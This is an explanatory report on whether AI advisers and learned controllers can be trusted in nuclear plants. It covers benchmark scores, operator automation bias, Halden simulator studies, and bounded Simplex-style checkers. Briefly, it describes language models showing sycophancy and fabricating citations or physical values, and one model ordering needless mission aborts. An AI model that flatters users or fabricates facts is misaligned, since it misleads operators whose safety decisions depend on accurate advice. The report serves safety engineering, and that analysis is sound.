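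Learned controllers can have the same weakness. The National Academies committee describes a drone trained by reinforcement learning that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, the human champions easily outperformed the learned controllers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty" (Gaulin, *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards*).

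One possible remedy is software that recognises unfamiliar conditions and hands over to people or simpler equipment. The committee wants research on this, but warns that such detectors depend on the training data varying in every way that matters, which nobody can check before deployment. A detector trained to recognise unusual pressures may not react to an unusual combination of ordinary pressures.

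### Fabrication and wording in language models

Language models have these problems and some of their own, including fabrication, which retrieval reduces but doesn't eliminate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval-augmented systems, cites legal research tools that fabricated material at rates of up to 33 per cent, contrary to their vendors' claims. Fabrication can occur when the retrieved passages are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, or when they contradict one another. In a multi-step system, a false statement from one step can become the starting point for the next.

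*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors from a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025. Fourteen teams spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on nuclear research problems. The models were good at summarising literature and planning work, but some gave wrong values for physical quantities or incorrect citations. The teams didn't measure how often these errors occurred.

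A language model's answer can also depend on how the user words the question. The National Academies committee warns of sycophancy, in which the model gives the answer the user seems to want. An engineer who asks "Is this vibration just bearing wear?" might get a different diagnosis from one who asks what could be causing the vibration. A test that words each question only one way wouldn't reveal this.

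*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure how language models perform when the wording of their instructions varies. It tested models on a simulated fault in an underwater vehicle, a shift in its centre of gravity, using three levels of prompt. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, included the true fault in its top three diagnoses in 85, 90 and 85 per cent of trials, while a smaller model, Nemotron Nano 12B, did so in 78, 68 and 60 per cent. The sample was too small to show whether the prompts caused the differences. All the models ranked the true fault first less often than they placed it in the top three, and one small model gave an instruction to abort the mission in every trial with a manageable fault.

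*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models diagnosing industrial faults from sensor readings often struggled to calibrate their predictions when faults recurred. Their explanations were still detailed and readable, so a user couldn't judge a diagnosis by how well the model explained it.

### Measured scores on nuclear questions

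The closest comparison with human operators uses the NRC's examination. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a freely available model small enough to run on one workstation. The test used 14 past exams on engineering fundamentals from 2015 to 2021, a total of 697 multiple-choice questions. Human candidates needed 80 per cent to pass.

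As released, the model scored 51.94 per cent and passed none of the 14 exam papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other NRC questions with worked explanations and let it search government handbooks. Its score rose to 79.77 per cent, and it passed 8 papers. About one answer in five was still wrong, and the papers didn't cover technical specifications or emergency procedures.

It can be fair to demand far more than 80 per cent from software, even though the NRC accepts that score from a person on the fundamentals paper. That paper was only one part of the human examination. Candidates also had to pass a written test on their own plant and an operating test, and the NRC doesn't base the case for a plant's safety on one operator's memory.

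*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 1,239 questions drawn from a nuclear engineering textbook. GPT-5.2 got about 80 per cent of the true-or-false questions right. Guessing alone gives 50 per cent, so a student who knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same. On numerical questions, where any answer within 15 per cent of the correct value was accepted, GPT-5.2 scored 67 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 72 per cent.

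In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to plant paperwork. They asked 200 questions about two chapters of the safety report for NuScale's small reactor. GPT-4.1 answered 81.5 per cent correctly when it used the evidence it had already collected to choose each search, but only 43.5 per cent when it searched the same documents without using that evidence. Accuracy therefore depends on the complete system, and a plant can't infer it from the model alone.

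| Test | Model and year of release | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC fundamentals examination | Gemma 4 31B (2026), as released | 51.9% |
| NRC fundamentals examination | Gemma 4 31B, with extra training and handbooks | 79.8% |
| Textbook questions | GPT-4o (2024) | 72.5% |
| Textbook questions | gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 79.2% |
| Textbook questions | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 78.4% |
| Textbook questions | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 78.9% |
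| NuScale safety report | GPT-4.1 (2025), weakest search method | 43.5% |
| NuScale safety report | GPT-4.1, best search method | 81.5% |

These scores don't predict how often an AI adviser would mislead a control-room crew, since none of the tests used live plant conditions. They can also overstate a model's ability. In the NuScale test, the right answer was "yes" for 98 per cent of the questions that called for a judgment, because a safety report describes a design that is meant to comply. Software that always answered "yes" would have done very well on those questions without detecting any violations.

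### What an update can change

A vendor can replace the model behind a product, and a higher average score doesn't guarantee that the new version is better at everything. In Hwang and colleagues' study, extra training together with the handbooks raised the score on text-only questions from 47 to 83 per cent, while the score on questions with a diagram or graph went from 71 to 68 per cent. There were only 136 questions with a diagram or graph, too few to establish a real decline, but the score on them clearly didn't rise as it did on text-only questions.

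The best search settings also changed after the extra training. The model had done better with handbooks divided at their section headings, but now did better with short, overlapping pieces of equal length. The differences were only about two percentage points, but they suggest that a plant should retest the whole system after an update, including parts the vendor didn't change.

On one 2015 paper, the trained model scored 11 points below its own average for that reactor type, while the original model scored only slightly below its average. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered the paper's topics poorly. They warn that an assistant wouldn't sound less confident on such topics, which is plausible, but they didn't measure confidence.

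A plant can avoid unannounced updates by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, as Hwang and colleagues did. The copy would then keep its known faults until the plant had tested a replacement.

### Testing a frozen model like other software

Supporters of AI can reply that a frozen model is just software, which nuclear engineers already know how to test. This argument is strong for a small controller. Suppose a tank controller reads only the water level and the inflow, each as one of 1,000 values, and doesn't store earlier readings. A computer can check its response to all one million possible inputs. Engineers would still have to show that these responses keep the tank at a safe level, but they wouldn't need statistics to know what the controller does.

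The argument weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. The forecasting model in Lim and colleagues' experiment had 105 input channels. Even if each channel had only ten possible values and past values were ignored, there would be 10¹⁰⁵ combinations. Language models have even more possible inputs. Hwang and colleagues set theirs to give the same answer whenever it received the same question, but that doesn't show how it would answer if an operator changed a few words.

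For conventional safety software, engineers supplement testing by comparing the program with a written specification, reviewing its logic and sometimes proving mathematically that it meets a requirement. A learned component has no such specification, as the National Academies committee points out, because training examples take its place. Reviewers can inspect the examples, but these don't specify what the software should do in cases that nobody included.

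### Functions that can tolerate errors

Many uses need nothing like one failure in a million. An engineer looking for a training manual can tolerate a search that fails one time in twenty, especially if the old method failed more often. Inside the control loop, the required reliability depends on what else stands between an error and harm. A simple calculation gives the failure probability *p* that a system may have:

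$$p = \frac{F}{d \times b}$$

*F* is the acceptable frequency of harmful events, *d* is how often the plant depends on the system, and *b* is the chance that every other safeguard fails. Suppose one harmful event in a million years is acceptable, the plant needs the adviser once in ten years, and the other safeguards all fail together one time in a thousand. The adviser may then fail one time in a hundred, and 300 successful trials would be enough to show that it meets this limit. An adviser with 94 per cent accuracy would fail six times as often as allowed, but the target is achievable.

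The weak point in this argument is *b*. If the disturbance that causes the software to err also misleads the crew, the other safeguards might fail one time in ten. The adviser could then be allowed to fail no more than one time in 10,000, and the test would need 30,000 trials. The argument for a lower target is therefore sound only when engineers have evidence that the safeguards fail independently of the AI in the situations where it is most likely to be wrong.

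### Newer models

Newer models make fewer mistakes. GPT-4o answered 27.5 per cent of the textbook questions incorrectly, compared with 21.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. That probably understates the progress, because Yuchi and colleagues told the models to answer without showing any reasoning, and newer models gain much of their strength from working through a problem. Stronger models have also appeared since the test.

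Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. An older language model wrote some of the questions, although people screened them. One sample question asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing one kilogram of uranium-235. The answer depends on the enrichment and on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, but the question gives neither.

Even so, error rates are still far above the strictest targets. If each new generation halved the error rate, it would take about 18 generations to get from 21 per cent to one in a million. For a function that is allowed to fail one time in a hundred, four or five generations would be enough, so newer models could plausibly meet the less strict targets within a few years.

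Better models don't reduce the number of trials needed to prove that a model meets a given target, and they make accurate marking more important. Jeon and colleagues marked answers automatically in two ways. One method checked whether the answer followed from the fetched text, and the other checked whether it was correct. The two methods agreed only 66 per cent of the time, partly because they measured different things. If the marking is wrong once in a hundred answers, no number of trials can show that a model is wrong only once in 10,000.

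## Would operators catch its mistakes?

An adviser that is wrong two times in a hundred could still be good enough for a control room if operators caught most of its mistakes. Utilities and vendors rely on this when they say a person stays in charge, and the EU's AI Act also refers to "human oversight". Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Operators who approve recommendations protect the plant only if they notice the wrong ones and have enough time and skill to do something better.

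### Why people miss a machine's errors

If software attributes a falling water-level reading to a faulty gauge, an operator with automation bias accepts this without reading a second gauge. If the software usually warns of trouble, the operator may also take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. Even a diligent operator can make these mistakes, because a tool that has been right 200 times in a row gives its user good reason to expect a correct answer next time, and checking takes time away from other work.

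Watching a machine work can also weaken situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Operators who open a valve by hand know that it is open and look for the effect, but after watching software carry out forty steps, they may not remember which valves it opened and may have to work this out when the software stops.

More operators will probably spend their shifts watching automatic systems. In *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability for First-of-a-Kind Technologies*, Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022) expect operators of small modular reactors to work this way and step in only occasionally. They cite a plan by the American developer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room.

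Operators' skills also fade. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, but Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that later operators would lack those skills. Bye has the same worry about a generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed. He still wants people in the loop, because some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be false. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of what can happen when belief in technology takes no account of people.

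### Trust and trustworthiness

When engineers say that people can trust a system, they often mean that its answers are good. Bye prefers to call this trustworthiness, since it is a property of the system. Trust is the user's attitude, and it may not match the system's record. Researchers call this mismatch miscalibrated trust, whether people trust software that gives wrong answers or distrust software that is always right.

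Operators can misjudge how far to trust a tool even after long experience with it. Suppose a tool is right 98 per cent of the time in normal operation but only 70 per cent of the time during disturbances. An operator who has used it for two years, almost entirely in normal operation, expects it to be right 98 per cent of the time, which is much too high during an accident.

### A wrong tick on the screen

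The best evidence on how operators handle faulty automation comes from the Halden project's laboratory in Norway, which opened in 1983. Professional crews run a simulated plant from a full control room while researchers watch from a gallery. Blackett and colleagues count nine full-scale studies of how people work with automation there.

One set of Halden experiments comes close to testing wrong advice. It used a computerised procedure system, which displays each step of a procedure and automatically checks whether the plant meets the step's condition. The researchers made this check fail by showing either a red cross when the plant met the condition or a green tick when it didn't.

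*Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that participants noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. This is probably because a cross interrupts the work and makes people look for a problem, while a tick lets them go on to the next step. Wrong advice from an AI system would usually resemble a false tick, because it would give the crew a way to proceed.

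The participants who missed the false ticks were non-licensed operators at a training centre. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and didn't show this weakness. Their written rules for running the control room required this, and they had trained for it. So a plant can influence how well its crews catch mistakes, but thorough checking takes effort. Bye cites Kim, Jung and Kim (2014), who found that confirmation tasks in computerised procedures added to the shift supervisor's workload.

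Bye's slides omit the number of participants and how long they took to notice a failure, so the results show which mistakes people tend to overlook but not how often they overlook them. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study that was probably the first of these experiments. The study also covered failure of the function that tracks the current step, and total loss of the system. The researchers wanted to explore how operators respond and to find topics for later research.

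### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Many human factors researchers expect that the more of a task a machine takes over, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Their earlier analysis of 18 studies supported it, finding that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. They acknowledge that few of those studies involved real operators in complex workplaces.

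Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four simulator studies of nuclear plants in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* and didn't find the expected losses. In a 2009 Halden experiment, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when a crew had lost track of events, using measures of awareness and performance, video, interviews and an expert observer's judgement. They chose 17 probable cases for closer study, but concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

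Some three-person crews in the 2009 experiment ran two simulated plants instead of one. According to Blackett and colleagues, these crews had better situation awareness than crews with one plant, although the results as a whole favoured one plant per crew. The two-plant crews may have put awareness ahead of other tasks, or made more use of the displays that showed what the automation was doing.

A 2002 study using the French utility EDF's simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how well people handled failures. This is weak evidence of safety because most participants were engineers, each worked alone, and none had to use the procedure system.

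The dispute centres on a Halden experiment, also from 2002, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used to test the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators worked with a procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. More automation didn't harm their handling of failures, and their measured situation awareness improved. But the operators themselves reported more difficulty with the procedures when automation was higher.

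Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure software kept working correctly. Software that helps people manage faults would hardly be expected to make them worse at it while it is working. Wickens and colleagues also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. And with eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect a real difference.

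Wickens and colleagues have the better argument about AI advice, because an experiment in which the software is always right can't show whether people would notice a mistake. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are still good evidence against assuming that automation always makes a professional crew less alert.

Some failures are harder to spot because every part of the software does what its designers intended. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) calls these systemic failures. A faulty sensor may feed the automation bad data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or an automatic system may hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tank leaks, a controller may open the feed valve wider to hold the level steady, so the operator sees a normal reading until the valve can't open any further. Halden has begun simulator experiments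 on such failures, with single operators and a small modular reactor. One aim is to find ways to help operators cope, but Skraaning's slides give no results.

### What operators could gain

Operators make mistakes without AI too, especially when an accident doesn't follow the usual pattern. In one Halden study, researchers rated how well each crew thought together and timed its diagnosis. In typical scenarios, the rating was almost unrelated to diagnosis time (a correlation of 0.01). In complex scenarios, crews with lower ratings tended to take longer (a correlation of −0.60). The chart of diagnosis times extends to 43 minutes for complex scenarios and 17 minutes for typical ones.

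Written procedures help less in these cases. When a steam generator tube breaks under typical conditions, the procedures lead the crew fairly directly to isolating the damaged steam generator. In another Halden study, crews facing unusual conditions had to go through several other procedures first, with little detailed guidance. An adviser that suggested the right cause early could save several minutes.

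AI might also help operators handle alarm floods after a disturbance. Bye says operators often read the alarms as a pattern to get an overview, and he thinks language models might help with this by supplementing the crew's own analysis. The operators could then compare the model's analysis with their own.

The right crew size depends on the control room's equipment. In an experiment published in 2000, two-person crews in an advanced control room performed better than four-person crews did there, according to Blackett and colleagues. In a conventional plant, four-person crews did better than three-person crews. So a plant can't assume that buying better software lets it cut staff. For small modular reactors, there is no reliable operating experience yet to show that automation and passive safety allow smaller crews, according to *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular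 Reactors (SMR)* (2026) by Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM.

### When advice makes things worse

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the operators. Suppose that operators working alone make the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time. An AI adviser is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so it is worse than they are, but they miss only 30 per cent of its mistakes. The share of decisions that end in an uncaught error is

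$$E = w \times m = 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.006$$

or 0.6 per cent, where *w* is how often the advice is wrong and *m* is how often operators miss it. The crew with the adviser makes 40 per cent fewer errors than the crew without it. If the operators come to rely on the software and miss 60 per cent of its mistakes, the figure doubles to 1.2 per cent, and they would do better without it. The break-even point is a miss rate of 50 per cent, the unaided error rate divided by the adviser's error rate.

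| Arrangement | Advice wrong | Wrong advice missed | Errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | – | – | 100 |
| Adviser, careful checking | 2% | 30% | 60 |
| Adviser, break-even | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Adviser, poor checking | 2% | 60% | 120 |
| Better adviser, poor checking | 1% | 70% | 70 |

The last row shows that a better adviser could produce a worse result. Its error rate is halved, but if this makes the operators check less and miss 70 per cent of the remaining mistakes, they make 70 errors instead of 60. A plant that updates its software would therefore need to measure again how often its operators miss mistakes, as well as how often the software makes them.

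The formula favors the adviser because it assumes that operators always accept good advice and always find the right answer after rejecting bad advice. Of 10,000 recommendations, 9,800 are right. If operators overrule one in 200 of these and make a mistake as a result, they add 49 errors. The careful crew would then make 109 errors, slightly more than it would without the adviser.

Everything turns on *m*, and small experiments can't measure it well. Suppose each of eight crews receives one piece of wrong advice and all eight catch it. By the same reasoning as for software trials with no failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent:

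$$(1-m)^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 0.31$$

That would show that the adviser helps in this example, though only in situations like the one tested. If two of the eight crews missed the mistake, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 60 per cent, and the experiment couldn't rule out that the adviser makes things worse.

### Remedies and their evidence

#### Showing reasons

Bye, following Skraaning and Jamieson, distinguishes two ways designers can explain a system. "Seeing-into" transparency shows how the system works inside, while "seeing-through" transparency shows what it is doing for the user and why. Bye doesn't expect to see into modern AI, but he thinks a system might be able to explain the reasons for its conclusions.

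Some evidence suggests that transparency helps with conventional automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) conclude in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that it may be a powerful way to offset the harm done when automation acts unseen on individual parts of a plant. But they warn against assuming that the same holds for automation that behaves like an agent, the kind most similar to an AI adviser. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) add in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that, after a failure, the plant's owner and the regulator must be able to trace what the automation did.

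A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis fluently, which could even make automation bias worse. A reason is most useful if the operator can check it without the software. An operator can confirm "Gauge B reads 40 centimetres lower than gauge A" in a few seconds, but "this pattern is typical of a gauge fault" gives them nothing specific to check.

#### Asking the operator to commit first

The software could hide its diagnosis until the operator has entered one. If the operator and the software make errors independently, at the rates in the example, they would disagree in about 3 per cent of decisions and both be wrong in only one in 5,000. Each disagreement would prompt the crew to look again, but it wouldn't show which diagnosis was right. In this example the operator would be right about two times in three when they disagree, so a rule to follow the software in those cases would do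 harm.

The benefit shrinks if the same gauge misleads both of them, because they would then agree on the wrong answer. Entering a diagnosis also takes time, so the method suits slow problems better than fast ones. None of the Halden experiments described above tested the method.

#### Practice without the tool

Regular simulator sessions with the adviser switched off would keep up the skills that Bainbridge and Bye expect to fade. They would also show managers whether a crew could still run the plant if the software failed. They are a sensible precaution, but the Halden results don't show how much practice a crew would need.

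There is slightly more evidence for having operators practice with a faulty tool, because the crew that checked everything had trained to do so. Bye goes further and proposes what he calls "a wild idea", in which a language model would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. He reports no test of it. Deliberately bad advice could cause an accident during a real disturbance, so the idea seems safer in a simulator.

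#### A second person outside the crew

Many plants have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who is supposed to give the crew independent advice. In a Halden study with Swedish operators, the advisor helped in some circumstances but didn't improve the crew's general performance. Bye's 2020 slides suggest that the advisor had become another member of the team and taken on tasks from the supervisor. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room, but this observation is preliminary, and Halden was planning an experiment on it in 2020. A plant with an AI advisor could similarly have someone study the instruments without seeing the software's advice.

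### NuHF-Claw

Very few experiments from 2025 or 2026 have tested AI advice on people in a nuclear control room. One recent design, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, tries to limit what an AI agent may do according to how likely the operator is to make a mistake. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, cite studies in which the reported share of human error incidents fell from 49 to 41 per cent as control rooms went digital. They argue that screens also brought new errors, such as losing one's way among the displays. Their system works in five steps:

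1. **Finding the fault.** A trained model reads the simulator's measurements and identifies what has gone wrong.
2. **Mapping the procedure.** Another program links each written step to the buttons and screens that the operator must use. Suggested actions have to follow these known paths, which is meant to stop a language model from inventing steps.
3. **Simulating the operator.** A model of human attention, memory and movement estimates how long a person would need.
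4. **Estimating error.** A program based on a language model estimates the chance of a mistake under the present conditions, such as stress or a complicated task.
5. **Limiting the agent.** A "safety gate" combines the estimates into one probability. If it is low, the software may help with minor screen navigation. If it is high, the software may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve them.

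The third step uses NRC guidance, which treats the time a person needs as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance of running out of time is

$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t_{\text{available}}/t_{\text{median}})}{0.28}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution. If a task typically takes five minutes and the plant allows eight, about 5 per cent of attempts would take too long. If the operator starts two minutes late, the figure rises to about 26 per cent. The program in the fourth step can take up to 150 seconds, so in a fast accident its estimate could be out of date before the gate uses it.

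Xiao and colleagues tested the design on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown procedures. They describe recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Six fits better with their three hours of data, because each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes. The system's time estimates closely matched the recorded mouse movements, and participants' questionnaires supported its workload estimates. The system scored the busiest operator's workload at about 56 out of 100, compared with 33 and 37 for the other two roles.

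These results support the model of the operator, but they don't show that the gate makes a plant safer. The paper claims that the system can hold back unsafe recommendations, but it doesn't report how many the system held back or whether the participants, none of whom were licensed operators, noticed wrong advice.

The gate requires human approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to judge a recommendation. This stops the software from acting alone, but the approval may be a weak check unless the gate also brings in a colleague who has time to review the recommendation.

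## Can the plant stay safe when the AI is wrong?

Operators will miss some of an AI system's mistakes, so engineers try to design a plant whose safety doesn't depend on the AI being right. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, recommends this approach. According to the paper, no method yet exists for working out how often an AI component will fail. But conventional equipment can limit the component's inputs and outputs, creating a bounded system that engineers can trust as a whole because its errors can do only known harm.

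Lee and White also want plants to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can then understand most of the ways it might fail. By that standard, a plant doesn't need AI to control the level in a tank if an ordinary controller can do it.

### How a bounded design works

Bounded designs usually follow a pattern called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), which applies the pattern to AI agents in engineering, traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and reports that it has since spread to aircraft and spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a safety limit, while a simpler backup controller continuously computes a safe command. Decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the machine. In one aircraft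 system that prevents collisions with the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

The complex controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, and the design treats both alike. Engineers verify the monitor, the decision logic and the backup, which are small enough to analyse, but they do not try to prove that the neural network is right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to restrict the learned controller's authority, which lasts only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold.

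### One bad command

Suppose a learned controller holds a reactor at 90 per cent power by moving one group of control rods. An unusual combination of genuine readings leads it to command the rods to withdraw by 40 centimetres. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that each centimetre of withdrawal adds half a percentage point of power within ten seconds.

1. Conventional software passes the controller only a few readings and discards any that are implausible. These readings are genuine, so this layer doesn't help.
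2. An output limit allows at most 2 centimetres of movement every ten seconds. The rods move 2 centimetres, and the controller repeats its command.
3. Before each movement, a simple checker adds the expected effect to the measured power and rejects any command that would take the reactor above 95 per cent. It accepts five movements and rejects the sixth.
4. The rejection also switches the rods to a conventional controller, which finds the coolant too hot for the turbine load and pushes the rods back in. The learned controller stays disconnected until an operator restores it.
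5. If the checker had failed, the withdrawal would have continued. After 19 movements, a little over three minutes, power would have reached 109 per cent, and the protection system would have dropped the rods using its own instruments.

The output limit gives the operators three minutes to notice the rising power and trip the reactor by hand. Without it, a single movement of 40 centimetres would have taken power past the trip point before anyone could respond.

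In this design, the learned controller could be wrong every day without endangering the fuel, as long as the other layers work. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how accurate the controller is.

### Where the limits come from

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a definition of a perfect checker:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \text{some } a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

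Here *s* is the state of the plant, *a* is the command, and *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) contains every command that keeps the plant inside a "safe set" of states. The checker passes safe commands unchanged and replaces the rest. The difficult part is the safe set, which includes only states from which later commands can still keep the plant safe. A tank with a normal amount of water is outside the set if it is draining faster than the feed valve can refill it. A checker that only compared the water level with a minimum would detect the problem too late.

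Someone therefore has to work out how the plant behaves, and may get it wrong. If each centimetre of rod in the example really added 0.8 points of power, a checker that looked only at rod position would still allow 10 centimetres and let power reach 98 per cent. The checker described above starts from the measured power each time, so it would stop the rod after three movements, at 94.8 per cent. That correction works only if power responds quickly. If power took a minute to settle, the checker would allow several more movements before the readings showed the error.

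Even a small rod's effect can be hard to measure. Theos and colleagues measured the effect of the extra rod at PUR-1 by moving it in small steps while an operator compensated. Above 30 centimetres, each step changed the neutron count so little that the detector's uncertainty made up a large part of the result. A limit based on those measurements would need a wider margin in that range. At a power plant, a rod's effect also changes as the fuel ages, so engineers would have to revise the limits during the life of the core.

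*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a method that doesn't require a verified backup. The computer repeatedly calculates a path along which the backup controller would bring the machine to safety, and it can switch to the latest such path at any moment. This reduces the work of setting limits in advance, but the path is only as good as the model used to calculate it.

### The cost of shutting down

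A nuclear plant has an advantage over an aircraft in flight because it can shut down. Tripping the reactor whenever the AI does something odd has its own risks, though, because the fuel still needs cooling afterwards, and the protection system and cooling pumps have to work each time.

If the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, a plant that trips once a year can expect one failed shutdown in 100,000 years. With the same equipment, a plant that trips ten times a year can expect one in 10,000 years. A 1,000-megawatt plant that shuts down for two days also loses $2.4 million worth of electricity, at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. Managers who lose that much to false alarms have a reason to loosen the checker's limits.

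An AI system can cause reactor trips without controlling any equipment. Lee and White imagine one that analyses maintenance records for the turbine, which is not a safety system, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which leads to a reactor trip, so the protection system has to act more often than it should. Checking only whether the software is connected to safety equipment would miss this risk.

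The choice of fallback therefore matters. A checker that wrongly rejected one in a million of a controller's once-a-second commands would do so about 32 times a year. The plant would be unusable if each false rejection tripped the reactor, but the rejections would only be a nuisance to operators if each one switched control of the rods to a conventional controller.

### Advice to a person with full authority

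A checker can reject a rod movement that exceeds set limits, but it has no comparable way to reject false advice. If an AI adviser wrongly reports that the core has plenty of cooling water, an operator may reduce the flow from an emergency pump, and the equipment will accept this as a legitimate command from a licensed person.

Something similar happened without AI at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The protection system tripped the reactor, which was its main job, and emergency cooling started automatically, as designed. But the operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the flow, and the core partly melted.

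Interlocks already check some of the operators' commands, such as certain rod movements, and designers could try to check the rest. But plants keep people in the control room partly to handle events that the designers failed to foresee, and a checker strict enough to stop every harmful action would also block some necessary ones. Operators therefore need broad authority, and bad advice could lead them to take any harmful action within it.

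A plant could partly limit the advice by restricting the software to naming one of the plant's approved procedures. This would prevent it from inventing a step, but it could still name the wrong procedure. Lee and White suggest conventional software, extra training and alarms for doubtful AI performance as further protection. These measures may well reduce the number of bad recommendations that operators follow, but none of them caps the harm from following one. The argument for bounded control therefore doesn't extend to decision support, even though an adviser that doesn't operate equipment looks like the more cautious choice.

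Where people have no time to check the output and a failure could seriously affect safety, Lee and White say that either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must be able to deal with its failure. They add that in some applications conventional equipment can't deal with such a failure effectively, and that a plant would find it very hard to justify using AI there.

### When the layers fail together

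The layers in the rod example protect the plant only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the learned controller and the checker read the same power detector, and it reads 10 points low. The checker will then allow withdrawals until its reading is 95 per cent, when the true power is 105. That leaves only the protection system, which uses separate detectors and trips four points above that true power.

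Buying a second copy of the software gives no protection against a fault in the software, since both copies will fail on the same input. Two different programs are better, but they tend to find the same situations hard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) points to the EL model, named after Eckhardt and Lee, which explains why engineers can't assume that such programs fail independently. If *θ* is the chance that a program fails on a particular demand, and *p* is its average over all demands, then

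$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The second term measures how much the difficulty varies from one demand to another. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but the chance of a joint failure depends on how alike the two are:

| Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands | Both fail |
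|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 in 1,000 |
| Different programs that find the same demands difficult | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fully independent programs | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Engineers can do better by forcing the programs to differ so that demands that are hard for one are easy for the other. In favourable cases, the pair can outperform independent programs. This is a good reason to build the checker from physical limits rather than train a second neural network on the same data. According to *GURU*, a 2024 NRC assessment also expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.

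The same paper on software diversity found that language models can cheaply produce many varied programs, which helps reliability, but the programs' failures are still correlated. Using different AI models also does little good if they all read the same records. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives a corrupted search index and shared sensor data as examples of evidence that can mislead several models at once. A reviewing agent like Nuclearn's could therefore be misled along with the agent it checks, even if it used a different model.

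The problem could spread beyond one site if plants share a supplier. Lee and White mention a possible common cause failure in an AI system that several reactors use. The US fleet is now adopting the same few products, so an error in one update could reach dozens of plants in the same week. Plants could reduce this risk by installing updates at different times.

### Why regulators distrust software in protection systems

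Nuclear regulators had these worries long before AI. Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the agency's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* that common cause failure in protection systems had been a concern since the mid-1960s. The first applications for digital protection equipment arrived in the 1970s.

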